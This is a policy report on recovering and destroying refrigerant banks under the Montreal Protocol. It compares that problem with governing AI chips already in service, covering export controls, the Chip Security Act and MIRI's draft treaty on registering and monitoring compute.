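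At the plant, a laboratory identifies the contents. Gas that is pure enough to clean goes back on the market, and the rest goes for destruction. Mercado and Brack assume that plants can reclaim 40 to 60 per cent of what arrives. Reclaiming costs less than destruction, but it earns money only if new gas is expensive enough for buyers to want the old. Modern refrigerants are often blends, which are hard to separate.

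Destruction is technically the most reliable step. Plants break the molecules apart with heat, and the treaty's approved methods must destroy at least 99.99 per cent of the gas. Prices vary with the method and the quantity:

- A large commercial rotary kiln (a rotating furnace for hazardous waste) charges $2 to $3 a kilogram, or $5 to $8 for small batches.
- Plasma arc costs about $8 at commercial scale and more than $20 in small units.
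- A cement kiln costs about $8.

Losses at each step multiply. If five steps each succeeded with 80 per cent of the gas, only a third would reach the end.

Mercado and Brack estimate that recovering and destroying the gas costs $20 to $30 a kilogram in total. Their figures for transport and destruction add up to $16 to $25, even if plants destroy all the gas. The remainder presumably covers recovery labour, testing, training and administration. An older estimate by COPA is $18 to $40 in cities and $34 to $48 in rural areas.

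Between 2009 and 2014 the Multilateral Fund supported trial destruction projects in nine developing countries. The projects destroyed 392 tonnes, mostly CFC-11 and CFC-12. The last column below shows the funding approved for each project per kilogram destroyed.

| Country | Tonnes destroyed | Where | Price of destruction ($/kg) | Approved funding ($ per kg destroyed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 194.8 | Rotary kiln | 8–12.50 | 11 |
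| Mexico | 113.2 | Plasma arc and cement kiln | 7.50–8 | 13 |
| Colombia | 15.1 | Incinerators | 5.20–6.20 | 82 |
| Türkiye | 9.2 | Rotary kiln in Poland | 1.87–2.45 | 124 |
| Nigeria | 1.5 | Rotary kiln | 29.82 | 648 |

Türkiye's low price is more likely due to its use of a foreign plant that was already burning other waste than to the quantity it gathered. Mercado and Brack attribute the price to quantity, but China destroyed 21 times as much and paid at least three times the price per kilogram. The price of destruction is also a poor guide to the cost of a project. In the table, Türkiye had the cheapest destruction but the second most expensive project, because its setup costs were spread over only nine tonnes. The projects may not have spent all their approved money, and some of it may have paid for equipment and training of lasting use.

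Small countries therefore do better to share a plant or adapt one they already have. A new rotary kiln in Ghana has cost more than $3 million. If it destroyed 10 tonnes of gas a year for 20 years, construction alone would add $15 to the cost of destroying each kilogram. Adapting a cement kiln in Indonesia cost about $50,000, and by 2009 it had destroyed more than 16 tonnes.

### Bans, levies, bounties and take-back

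Countries have put the duty to recover gas on different people and have charged different people for it.

| Scheme | Who must act | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US venting ban and licensing | Technicians | Equipment owner | At servicing or disposal |
| Australian levy | Importers | Buyers of new refrigerant | At import |
| New Zealand bounty | Nobody yet | Buyers of new HFCs | At import |
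| Japanese appliance take-back | Retailers and manufacturers | Last owner | At disposal |
| Japanese car take-back | Manufacturers and importers | First buyer | At purchase |
| German appliance take-back | Manufacturers | Manufacturers, by market share | As costs arise |
| Carbon credits | Nobody | Companies offsetting their emissions | After destruction |

In the United States, rules under Section 608 of the Clean Air Act require technicians to be certified and to recover refrigerant before they open or scrap a machine. The rules cost the government little, but inspectors rarely see the work done on rooftops, and a technician who vents the gas can undercut one who recovers it. The firms' complaints to the EPA in 2014 suggested that many technicians decide whether to recover the gas based on its resale value rather than the law. Certification still helps. Mercado and Brack report that countries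 with thorough certification, such as Australia, recover significantly more than countries with voluntary schemes, but do not quantify the difference.

The Australian refrigeration industry set up Refrigerant Reclaim Australia in 1993, and importers must now join an approved scheme of this kind to keep their licences. They pay a levy on the refrigerant they bring in. The levy pays for transport, testing and destruction, and the scheme gives technicians and wholesalers a rebate for each kilogram they return. By 2024 it had collected more than 10,000 tonnes, an average of about 320 tonnes a year. The authorities only have to police a small number of importers, and technicians earn money by returning the gas.

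A levy on new gas can also cover old gas whose destruction nobody paid for in advance, such as CFC-12 from the 1980s. But as the Kigali Amendment reduces imports, the levy brings in less money while machines filled in earlier years continue to reach the scrapyard, so the scheme has to save money early or raise its rate.

For developing countries, Mercado and Brack suggest a flat levy of $1 to $2 a kilogram on the five to ten largest importers. If recovery costs $20 to $30 a kilogram, the levy on 100 kilograms of new gas would pay to recover 3 to 10 kilograms of old gas. The levy would be simple to run, but it could not pay for a national programme by itself.

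New Zealand relies on a bounty for returning old refrigerant. Importers of HFCs pay the country's carbon price, and firms earn emission units by destroying or exporting HFCs. At the 2024 price of NZ$71.97 a tonne, the charge on a kilogram of HFC-134a, which has a warming potential of 1,430, was about NZ$103. Revenue from this system supports Cool-Safe, the scheme that pays the bounty. Cool-Safe raised the bounty from NZ$25 to NZ$40 a kilogram in 2024, and pays more for deliveries of 200 kilograms or more. It has destroyed an average of 35 tonnes a year and helped to pay for a plasma plant that opened in March 2026. New Zealand now recovers 11 per cent of the refrigerant in old equipment, still well below the rate in countries with compulsory schemes. The government intends to make Cool-Safe compulsory too.

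A bounty can be abused if it exceeds the price of new gas, because people can then buy new gas and hand it in. New Zealand's import charge protects it against this, but HFCs are cheap in many developing countries. Mercado and Brack recommend bounties of $15 to $40 a kilogram there, with no certificate required at first. They also report that collectors in Chinese and Thai electronic-waste schemes exaggerated the amounts they had gathered, and a bounty without checks would invite the same fraud. Norway taxes HFCs by warming potential and refunds the tax when someone sends the gas for destruction. This carries less risk, because buying new gas to claim the refund would lose money.

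Japan's two take-back laws differ in when people pay. Since 2001, households discarding a refrigerator or air conditioner have paid a fee to the retailer, who returns it to a manufacturer for recycling, with a paper record for each appliance. The fee gives owners a reason to dump the machine instead. Under the car law, adopted in 2002, the buyer pays when buying the car, so the last owner saves nothing by abandoning it.

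European Union law makes manufacturers pay to collect and treat old electrical appliances. In Germany, each manufacturer pays in proportion to its current market share. Firms still in business therefore pay for machines whose makers have closed, which matters for equipment that lasts decades.

Italy recovered 90 per cent of its halon stock, the highest rate in Mercado and Brack's survey, after requiring sellers of replacement products to pay at least 70 per cent of the cost of destruction. In practice, the sellers paid all of it. Halon cylinders are large, few and easy to find. Refrigerant schemes have had much lower recovery rates. Mercado and Brack conclude that industry-led programmes with legal backing "can achieve high recovery rates", but the range they report, 20 to 30 per cent, supports a more modest claim.

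### The dispute over carbon credits

A company that destroys old refrigerant can sell carbon credits, each representing prevented emissions equivalent to one tonne of carbon dioxide. The buyer uses the credit to offset a tonne of its own emissions. In Ghana, the American firm Tradewater destroyed more than 15 tonnes of CFC-12 and generated over 150,000 credits. In Thailand, it worked with the customs service to destroy the contents of more than 10,000 cylinders seized from smugglers. It estimated that this would prevent emissions equivalent to 1.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

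Supporters of credits can point out that no one else was paying to destroy this gas, and that a country needs neither a levy nor a licensing system to take part. Destruction is permanent, whereas a forest that earns credits may later burn, and a plant can weigh and test the gas before destroying it. *MOP37 Side Event*, a summary of a session held during the parties' November 2025 meeting, reports that Director Kato of OECC made a similar case for Japan's Joint Crediting Mechanism, saying that its measurement and verification rules produce highly credible credits. The mechanism has supported HFC destruction in Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines.

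Credits can also cover the full cost of recovering most of today's refrigerants. Mercado and Brack disagree, saying that at $20 to $30 a tonne of CO2 equivalent, credits could pay for destroying gases with a warming potential above 2,000 but would fall far short of the cost of collection, transport and training. But at those prices, a kilogram of gas with a potential of 2,000 would earn $40 to $60, and the whole chain costs $20 to $30 a kilogram by their own estimate. A kilogram of CFC-12 would earn at least $218. Their argument does hold for newer refrigerants with low warming potentials, or if the price of credits collapses.

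The more serious objections concern whether the credits are honest.

- **Baselines.** The number of credits depends on how much gas would have escaped without the project, and nobody can observe that. Cylinders in a customs warehouse might have leaked over decades, or the government might have destroyed them.
- **Additionality.** A credit is worthless if the destruction would have happened anyway. A government that makes destruction compulsory undermines its own claim to credits, so it has a reason to put off the law. According to Mercado and Brack, the treaty's technical panel has found that destruction succeeds only where regulation drives it.
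- **Stockpiling.** Owners may hold gas back until the rules make it eligible, and factories may make gas in order to destroy it.

Experience supports all three concerns. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, rich countries could buy credits from projects in developing countries. A 2016 analysis found that 85 per cent of these projects were unlikely to have delivered real and additional cuts, and only 2 per cent were likely to have. The system also gave HCFC-22 factories a reason to make extra HFC-23 so they could be paid to destroy it. The European Union barred credits for destroying HFCs from its carbon market in 2013.

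The risk that factories will make gas just to destroy it depends on the gas. Factories in developing countries can lawfully make HCFC-22 until 2030. At $20 a tonne, destroying a kilogram would earn about $36, so this would be profitable wherever new HCFC-22 costs less than that. Verra, which runs a large voluntary credit registry, recently extended its rules to cover stockpiled HCFCs and some HFCs. The new rules also allow a country to subtract the destroyed gas from its production figure under the treaty. Destroying a kilogram could then earn a credit and also allow the country to produce another kilogram.

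California's rules are much tighter. The state accepts credits for destroying only six CFC refrigerants, and the gas must come from American sources and be destroyed in the United States. Nobody can lawfully make new CFCs for sale as refrigerant, so the main remaining doubt is whether the old gas would have escaped if it had not been destroyed.

Mercado and Brack oppose any use of voluntary credits in managing banks. They would accept credits under the Paris climate agreement only if buyers paid for destruction alone, let the host country choose which gases to destroy, allowed no extra production in return and left behind a permanent means of destruction. Their case is persuasive for HCFCs and HFCs but weaker for CFCs from old machines. Credits raise little money in any case. Sales in the market category that includes refrigerant destruction fell from $50.2 million in 2023 to $20.8 million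 in 2024, less than 3 per cent of the lowest estimate of a worldwide programme's annual cost.

### What a worldwide programme would cost

That estimate comes from EIA. Mercado and Brack put the cost of recovering and treating 37,500 to 100,000 tonnes a year at $0.7 billion to $3 billion, multiplying the lower tonnage by $20 a kilogram and the higher by $30.

To compare this with other climate measures, they took the midpoint of $25 a kilogram. A kilogram of gas with a warming potential of 10,000 is equivalent to 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so preventing its release costs $2.50 a tonne. For a gas with a potential of 1,500, the cost is $16.67 a tonne. Carbon capture typically costs $50 to $100 a tonne, and permits in the EU's carbon market averaged about $88 in December 2025.

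The upper end of the range is the better guide to future costs because few machines still contain CFC-12. COPA's estimate of the whole bank implies an average warming potential of about 1,750, which gives a cost of about $14 per tonne of CO2 equivalent.

The calculation also counts every recovered kilogram as an avoided emission, although plants would reclaim about half and sell it to refill other machines. Reclaimed gas prevents emissions only if it replaces gas that a factory would otherwise have made. Where a limit is holding production down, factories may make their full allowance anyway, and the reclaimed gas adds to the supply. If only the destroyed share counted, the cost at a potential of 1,500 would rise to between $28 and $42 a tonne, which is still below the price of carbon in Europe.

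At the average global warming potential, the 37,500 to 100,000 tonnes of gas in a programme of this size is equivalent to 66 to 175 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is only 4 to 12 per cent of the 1.5 billion tonnes that Mercado and Brack believe escapes from banks each year. They also cite a potential saving of 91 billion tonnes by 2100, but put the cost at about $30 billion a year, at least ten times that of the programme they call realistic.

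Other estimates are higher because they assume that more gas can be recovered. The treaty's task force put the cost of destruction alone at $675 million a year if plants charged $3 a kilogram, and at $4.5 billion a year if they charged $20. COPA's figure of about $7 billion covers only Article 5 parties, although Mercado and Brack treat it as a global total. The figure also uses costs from 2009 and 2010 and assumes that plants destroy everything they receive.

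### A duty the parties did not adopt

The parties' first general decision on banks, Decision XX/7 of 2008, invited the Multilateral Fund to consider pilot projects for collecting and destroying unwanted gas. It did not require anyone to collect the gas.

Campaigners wanted a binding rule. EIA's *Recovery and Destruction of ODS Banks*, written during negotiations for a post-2012 climate treaty, describes a proposed amendment that would have required developed countries to recover and destroy a set percentage of their banks in certain sectors. It would also have authorised the Multilateral Fund to pay for a worldwide programme in developing countries. EIA warned that gas equivalent to about 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would escape within five years, out of a manageable total of 16 to 17 billion tonnes.

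The treaty does not require countries to destroy a set percentage of their banks. Such a target would have been hard to enforce, because a government has to know the size of its bank before anyone can check whether it has destroyed a tenth of it. That was a reason to require inventories first. The Multilateral Fund supported no further destruction projects between the end of the pilots and 2022.

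### The same choice for HFCs

The 2016 Kigali Amendment again limited production and consumption, this time of HFCs, but HFC banks will keep growing until about 2030.

The best argument for this choice is that it should prevent more emissions than destroying the old gas could. HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016. The Ozone Secretariat expects the amendment to prevent emissions equivalent to more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, while estimates of the entire bank of old gas range from 13 to 24 billion tonnes. Not making a kilogram of gas also costs far less than finding it 15 years later. The Secretariat adds that substitutes already existed for many uses, so a limit on supply suited HFCs better than the emission targets of the climate treaties. Governments could also use the customs controls, licences and fund they already had.

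This does not explain why the parties did not add a recovery duty. They were able to write a rule on emissions in the Kigali Amendment, which requires the destruction of HFC-23 at chemical plants. In *Lifecycle Refrigerant Management*, White, Smith and colleagues (2026) call the refrigerant already in use one of two critical gaps in the amendment. The long schedule widens that gap. Limits for most developing countries began in 2024, and those for a smaller group that includes some of the hottest countries begin in 2028. Equipment sold in developing countries in 2030 may run until the 2040s. Because the HFC limits never reach zero, some machines will continue to receive new gas indefinitely.

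Technicians have a reason to collect used HFCs because limits make new HFCs scarcer and recovered HFCs are still legal to sell. European technicians lost that reason to collect HCFCs when the EU banned all HCFC refills in 2015. The incentive to collect HFCs is weaker in countries where new HFCs are still cheap.

In a decision that accompanied the amendment, the parties asked the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee to consider paying for the management of used and unwanted gas. Nine years later, in 2025, the committee was still discussing how to act on that request, according to its annual report to the parties, published by UNEP.

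### Plans first, money later

The committee did agree in December 2022 to pay for disposal planning. Under the Multilateral Fund's *Decision 91/66* (2022), a developing country could apply for $70,000 to $100,000, depending on its past HCFC consumption, to draw up an inventory of used or unwanted gas and a plan for collecting and disposing of it. The plan had to describe a business model and the duties of manufacturers and distributors. Countries had 24 months from approval to finish.

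By the time the offer closed in December 2025, the Fund had approved $12.04 million for 128 countries and one regional project, according to Mercado and Brack. The Ozone Secretariat puts the number of countries at 127. Only 16 eligible countries had not applied.

At the same meeting, the committee put off the question of paying to carry out the plans until its first meeting of 2027, when it will consider funding rules. By then some inventories will be more than a year old, and the equipment they list will have kept leaking. There is a case for waiting, since the committee can set sensible prices only when it knows what countries have found. A study of the Fund's earlier recovery projects is also due at the end of 2026. Meanwhile, some countries can buy recovery equipment through their existing plans for phasing out HCFCs and reducing HFCs.

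It is less clear whether there will be enough money. *Issues for discussion* (2026), the Ozone Secretariat's note for the November meeting, reports that in July 2026 governments asked the technical panel to estimate the cost of carrying out the bank plans in 2027–2029, as a high-end option. The panel's final estimate of the Fund's total needs for those years was $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November the parties agreed on $695 million, which is 41 to 57 per cent of that estimate, and only $360 million of it is new money. The total comes to about $232 million a year for everything the Fund does.

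The size of the carry-over somewhat supports the view that the Fund had more than it could spend. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* reports that the United States argued a year earlier that the previous budget had been too high and that the committee would probably approve little more than half of it. Parties also disputed whether the Fund's needs should include work beyond treaty compliance, such as reducing emissions from banks. The treaty does not require countries to empty their banks, so that work is easier to cut than help with meeting HCFC and HFC deadlines.

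The November 2026 meeting approved one more way to destroy refrigerant, a steam plasma arc that Canada had submitted for evaluation by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Many countries may still have difficulty finding a plant. The parties had invited every government to report by May 2026 what reclamation and destruction facilities it had and whether they could accept foreign gas. By August, 33 of the treaty's 198 parties had replied, and Argentina and Peru were the only developing countries among them.

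## How far the comparison with AI chips holds

AI chips are processors built to do the very large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that governments might control these chips because large numbers of them are detectable, advanced training needs many of them, they are easy to count, and few companies make them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that rules could leave consumer hardware alone, because AI chips are a small and distinct subset of computer chips.

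The AI chip industry is even more concentrated than CFC manufacture was. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the printing machines TSMC needs. These figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI's technical governance team. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States has a narrower aim of keeping advanced chips out of China.

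A limit on new chips does not affect the chips customers already have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a government can add a security feature to every new chip by going to a handful of suppliers. Adding it to an old chip requires finding the chip first.

### How many chips are in service

Epoch AI, a research group, counts chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The TPUv7, one of Google's newer chips, counts as about 2.3. The unit puts different chips on one scale, as ozone depletion potential does for gases.

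Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take six. The total sold tripled during 2025. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also from Epoch AI, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the total sold would pass 50 million by the end of 2026.

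Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* builds these totals from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, much as analysts built the early gas inventories from sales data. In most of its ranges, the high estimate is about twice the low one. It does not subtract retired chips, because sales have grown so fast that the last two years' shipments would be a large majority of the stock even if no chip ever wore out. Many CFC chillers ran for decades, whereas Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of a chip at 3 to 6 years, though it calls the exact figure controversial.

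About 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025.

### The bank equation for chips

The bottom-up equation for gas also works for chips, with retirements in place of leaks:

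Stock(t) = (1 − retirement rate) × Stock(t−1) + Sales(t)

The numbers below are invented. There are 100 chips in service today, and 15 per cent of the stock retires each year. In one case sales stop now. In the other, customers buy 100 chips in the first year and twice as many in each later year.

| Years from now | Today's chips still running | Total stock if sales double yearly | Today's chips as a share of that total |
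|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 85 | 185 | 46% |
| 2 | 72 | 357 | 20% |
| 3 | 61 | 704 | 9% |
| 5 | 44 | 2,788 | 1.6% |

If sales stop, 44 per cent of the chips remain after five years. If sales keep doubling, those older chips become a tiny share of the total, and a rule that covers only new chips soon covers nearly all chips. A government that expects growth to continue could therefore reasonably ignore the old stock.

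That reasoning fails for a government that intends to end growth. If sales double every year for five years and then stop, 2,788 chips are in service when the ban starts. Five years later 1,237 are still running, which is 12 times today's stock. The faster an industry is growing, the more equipment a delayed production limit leaves in use. Governments faced the same problem with HFCs, whose banks will keep growing until about 2030.

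The result depends heavily on the retirement rate. At 25 per cent a year, 24 per cent of the chips remain after five years instead of 44. A constant rate is also unrealistic for a young fleet. If sales had doubled every year until the ban and every chip lasted exactly five years, about three-quarters of the stock would still be running after three years, about half after four and none after five.

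A ban would probably lengthen chips' lives as well. Owners retire chips partly because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, and that reason weakens when newer ones are no longer for sale. The 3-to-6-year lifespan estimate comes from a market with plentiful replacements and may be too low under a ban.

### Which rules reach the old stock

US export controls apply when a chip moves. They restrict sales to dozens of countries, and a foreign buyer may also need permission to transfer a chip. They don't apply to a chip that stays where its first lawful buyer put it, even if the user changes. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).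 The Montreal Protocol has a similar gap, since its consumption figures leave out the gas inside imported air conditioners.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would add a check on where exported chips end up. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on any covered chip that is "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred" to or within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, hardware or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that periodic audits give a smuggler time to move chips before the inspectors arrive, and that the one-year deadline is too long.

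Under that wording, a chip already in a Malaysian data centre would be exempt from the requirement unless someone moved or resold it after the rule took effect. The requirement would not cover chips in the United States, the largest group. When Congress taxed CFCs in 1990, it dealt with a similar gap by also taxing the stock that dealers already held. The March text would give the Commerce Department no comparable power over chips already in place.

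Nobody disputes that checking locations would help, but people disagree about whether it can be done. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, the opposite. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

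The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Its sponsors want to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The US government currently allows sales of an older chip, the H200, to China case by case.

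Smuggling is one reason for the haste. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time Huang had acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang also said that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that it did not want them to look at some of the boxes. He testified, however, that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

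Huang gave no number. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. That would be 0.5 to 5 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of that year. Their estimate is as hard to check as the estimates of CFC smuggling in the 1990s.

MIRI's draft treaty is the proposal that deals most directly with old chips. It covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to

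- find every such group and bring it into a declared site that inspectors can visit
- register the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and update the register at least every 90 days
- give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and wait for approval.

Owners could keep their chips. A large data centre would stay where it is and be monitored, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a shared site and use it remotely. Governments could also buy chips.

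The draft treaty's timetable looks optimistic. Its text sets a 120-day deadline for everything above 16 H100-equivalents, but according to an appendix, authorities are expected to need up to two years to find clusters of between 16 and 100.

| Measure | New chips | Chips already in service |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Licences or bans, by destination | Covered only when someone re-exports or transfers them |
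| Chip Security Act (March 2026 text) | Security mechanism on exported chips | Covered only when someone moves or resells them abroad |
| MIRI draft treaty | Tracked from the factory to a declared site | Registered and gathered above 16 H100-equivalents |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes chip registries, along with caps on computation and licences that chips can check offline, as part of a "pause button" for AI development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys such plans and finds that they all depend on technical mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on, such as on-chip meters that record how much computing a chip has done.

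### Who has compared AI with the Montreal Protocol

Several works on AI mention the ozone treaty, mostly as an example of successful cooperation. MIRI's draft cites it once, to show that countries change domestic law to carry out a treaty. Congress amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Protocol. Aaron Scher's talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, lists the ban on CFCs among several precedents. Scher warns that such precedents show only that governments have done something similar before, and do not make the plan normal or safe.

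*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the comparison for a different purpose. It compares the harm CFC appliances did to third parties with the environmental harm from AI's energy use.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Dlal objects to treating the Protocol as encouragement for harder problems such as AI. He calls ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because a few firms made the gases and substitutes were easy to find. One reply was that AI is also concentrated, with a handful of leading developers in one country. Both points are fair, but they concern new production. The gas already in equipment has been harder to deal with. Thirty years after the phase-out, much of it has escaped and governments are still counting the rest.

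The comparison below, between banked gas and chips in service, does not come from any of these works.

### Escaping gas and running chips

A kilogram of CFC-12 does its damage once, after it leaves the machine. A chip can do harm only while it runs, and running it does not use it up. The outflow in the bank equation, the share that leaves the bank each year, therefore measures pollution in the case of the gas but a reduction in potential harm in the case of chips.

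The biggest flaw in the comparison is that old chips are easier to regulate than old CFCs. Where governments ignored CFCs in old equipment, the gas eventually did nearly all the damage it could. If a government stops new chips and ignores old ones, the stock will still shrink as chips are retired, as long as they are not resold to someone the rules were meant to exclude.

Waiting still has drawbacks, partly because a large cluster works so quickly. MIRI's draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. MIRI calculates that 10,000 H100s could do that many in a little over a day, so they could complete many such runs in one extra year of service. A chiller that leaks for another year, by contrast, adds a small and predictable amount of damage.

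A chip can also become more potent after its sale, because better training methods let developers do more with it, whereas the ozone depletion potential of CFC-11 does not change. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that regulators may have to monitor more chips over time for this reason. If 15 per cent of an old fleet retires each year, methods that improve by about 18 per cent a year are enough to cancel the decline. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware, which a gas treaty does not need to do.

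Chips are also not harmful by nature, whereas CFC-12 does no good once it is vented into the air. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) warns that "compute is not harm" in a discussion of permit schemes for computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest ran things such as recommendation systems, smaller language models, and tools for biology and robotics.

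Halon is the closer case because a charged fire system is useful every day that it sits there, and the policy question was which owners should keep it. MIRI's plan resembles Australia's halon policy, under which owners needed approval to keep a system and had a central place to send the rest. The plan would be easier on owners in one respect, since a company that handed over a small cluster could still use it over the internet, while a company that gave up its halon had to buy another fire system. It would be harder on inspectors, who would have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are, whereas a stored halon cylinder needs only a leak check.

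Scrapping old chips, like destroying halon, helps for good only if nobody makes replacements.

MIRI's draft has a provision similar to the servicing tail. Its governing council could cap annual chip production at a level that allows replacement of ageing chips and modest growth. Replacement alone would be a far larger allowance than any in the Montreal Protocol, whose HCFC tails are 0.5 and 2.5 per cent of a past year's consumption. If 15 per cent of chips are retired each year, keeping 20 million H100-equivalents in service takes 3 million new ones a year, more than a fifth of all the computing power sold in 2025. A treaty that let owners replace every worn-out chip would preserve the installed base indefinitely, so its drafters would have to decide whether they want that base to shrink.

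### What could take the place of refill gas

Governments could influence machines they never inspected by controlling the supply of refill gas, because leaky machines could not run for long without it. AI chips do not need refilling, but they depend on spare parts, software and electricity, which give regulators varying amounts of influence.

**Spare parts** are the nearest equivalent, since servers need working memory, fans, power supplies and network equipment. But an owner with thousands of servers can keep most of them running with parts from broken ones, and the supply of those parts grows as the fleet ages. MIRI's draft includes measures to cut off this supply. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell components without permission. Governments would also monitor the repair trade and buy broken chips at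 a reduced price.

The draft counts the computing power of a whole cluster, so regulators would not have to decide how many parts an owner can replace before an old machine counts as new. This avoids the problem the US Environmental Protection Agency had with air conditioners sold without refrigerant.

Software updates give much weaker leverage, because a chip keeps calculating without its latest patch, whereas a chiller stops cooling without refrigerant. Scher and colleagues suggest adding location tracking to the firmware, the basic software built into a chip, and releasing it only with security patches that owners want. They concede that owners could decline the update and that a determined government could probably defeat the tracking. According to Mollman, Nvidia says it has already deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips and prevent smuggling.

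Refrigeration equipment needs refills because its seals wear out, which happened to give regulators leverage. A chip that needed regular permission to run would create a similar but stronger dependence. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that would disable a chip unless several governments kept renewing its licence. Manufacturers would have to build in the locks before sale, so this could work only for chips made after a rule required them.

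Some monitoring devices could be fitted to chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a device placed beside the chip to confirm its location would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and install. In the invented example above, 61 to 72 per cent of the chips would still be running then. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that an added device may be easier for an attacker to detach than a built-in one, and so may need a tamper-resistant enclosure.

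*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that separate sensors watching the chips from outside avoid the worst of these security problems, but that even at their best they suit only agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. For gas, that tolerance does little harm, because missing 5 per cent of the bank means missing about 5 per cent of the damage. For chips, the harm depends on whether the missing 5 per cent is scattered across offices or wired together in one building.

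Electricity gives governments the most leverage over large sites. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other equipment roughly double the total for a data centre. Ten thousand H100s need about 14 megawatts, which usually requires a dedicated grid connection that a government can order the utility to cut. But sixteen need only about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as two or three home car chargers. Electricity also has many other uses, so a government cannot ration it for AI chips as it rationed HCFC-22 for old air conditioners.

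### Large data centres and insulating foam

Most AI chips are far easier to reach than gas in foam, because five companies own most of them and keep them in large buildings that have been photographed from above.

The difficulty grows as clusters shrink. The table gives MIRI's assessment, which assumes chips work at half their top speed. The last two columns show how useful MIRI considers each method for a government looking inside its own country.

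| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Expected date of registration | Satellite and aerial images | Sales records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Not useful | Somewhat useful |
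| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not useful | Somewhat useful |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | Not useful | Not useful |

The most dangerous clusters of AI chips are also the easiest to find. Gas regulators did not have this advantage, because a kilogram of halon did as much harm from a forgotten extinguisher as from a computer room. A chip regulator can ignore the smallest holdings with little risk as long as nobody combines them, so the draft would have governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of loose chips.

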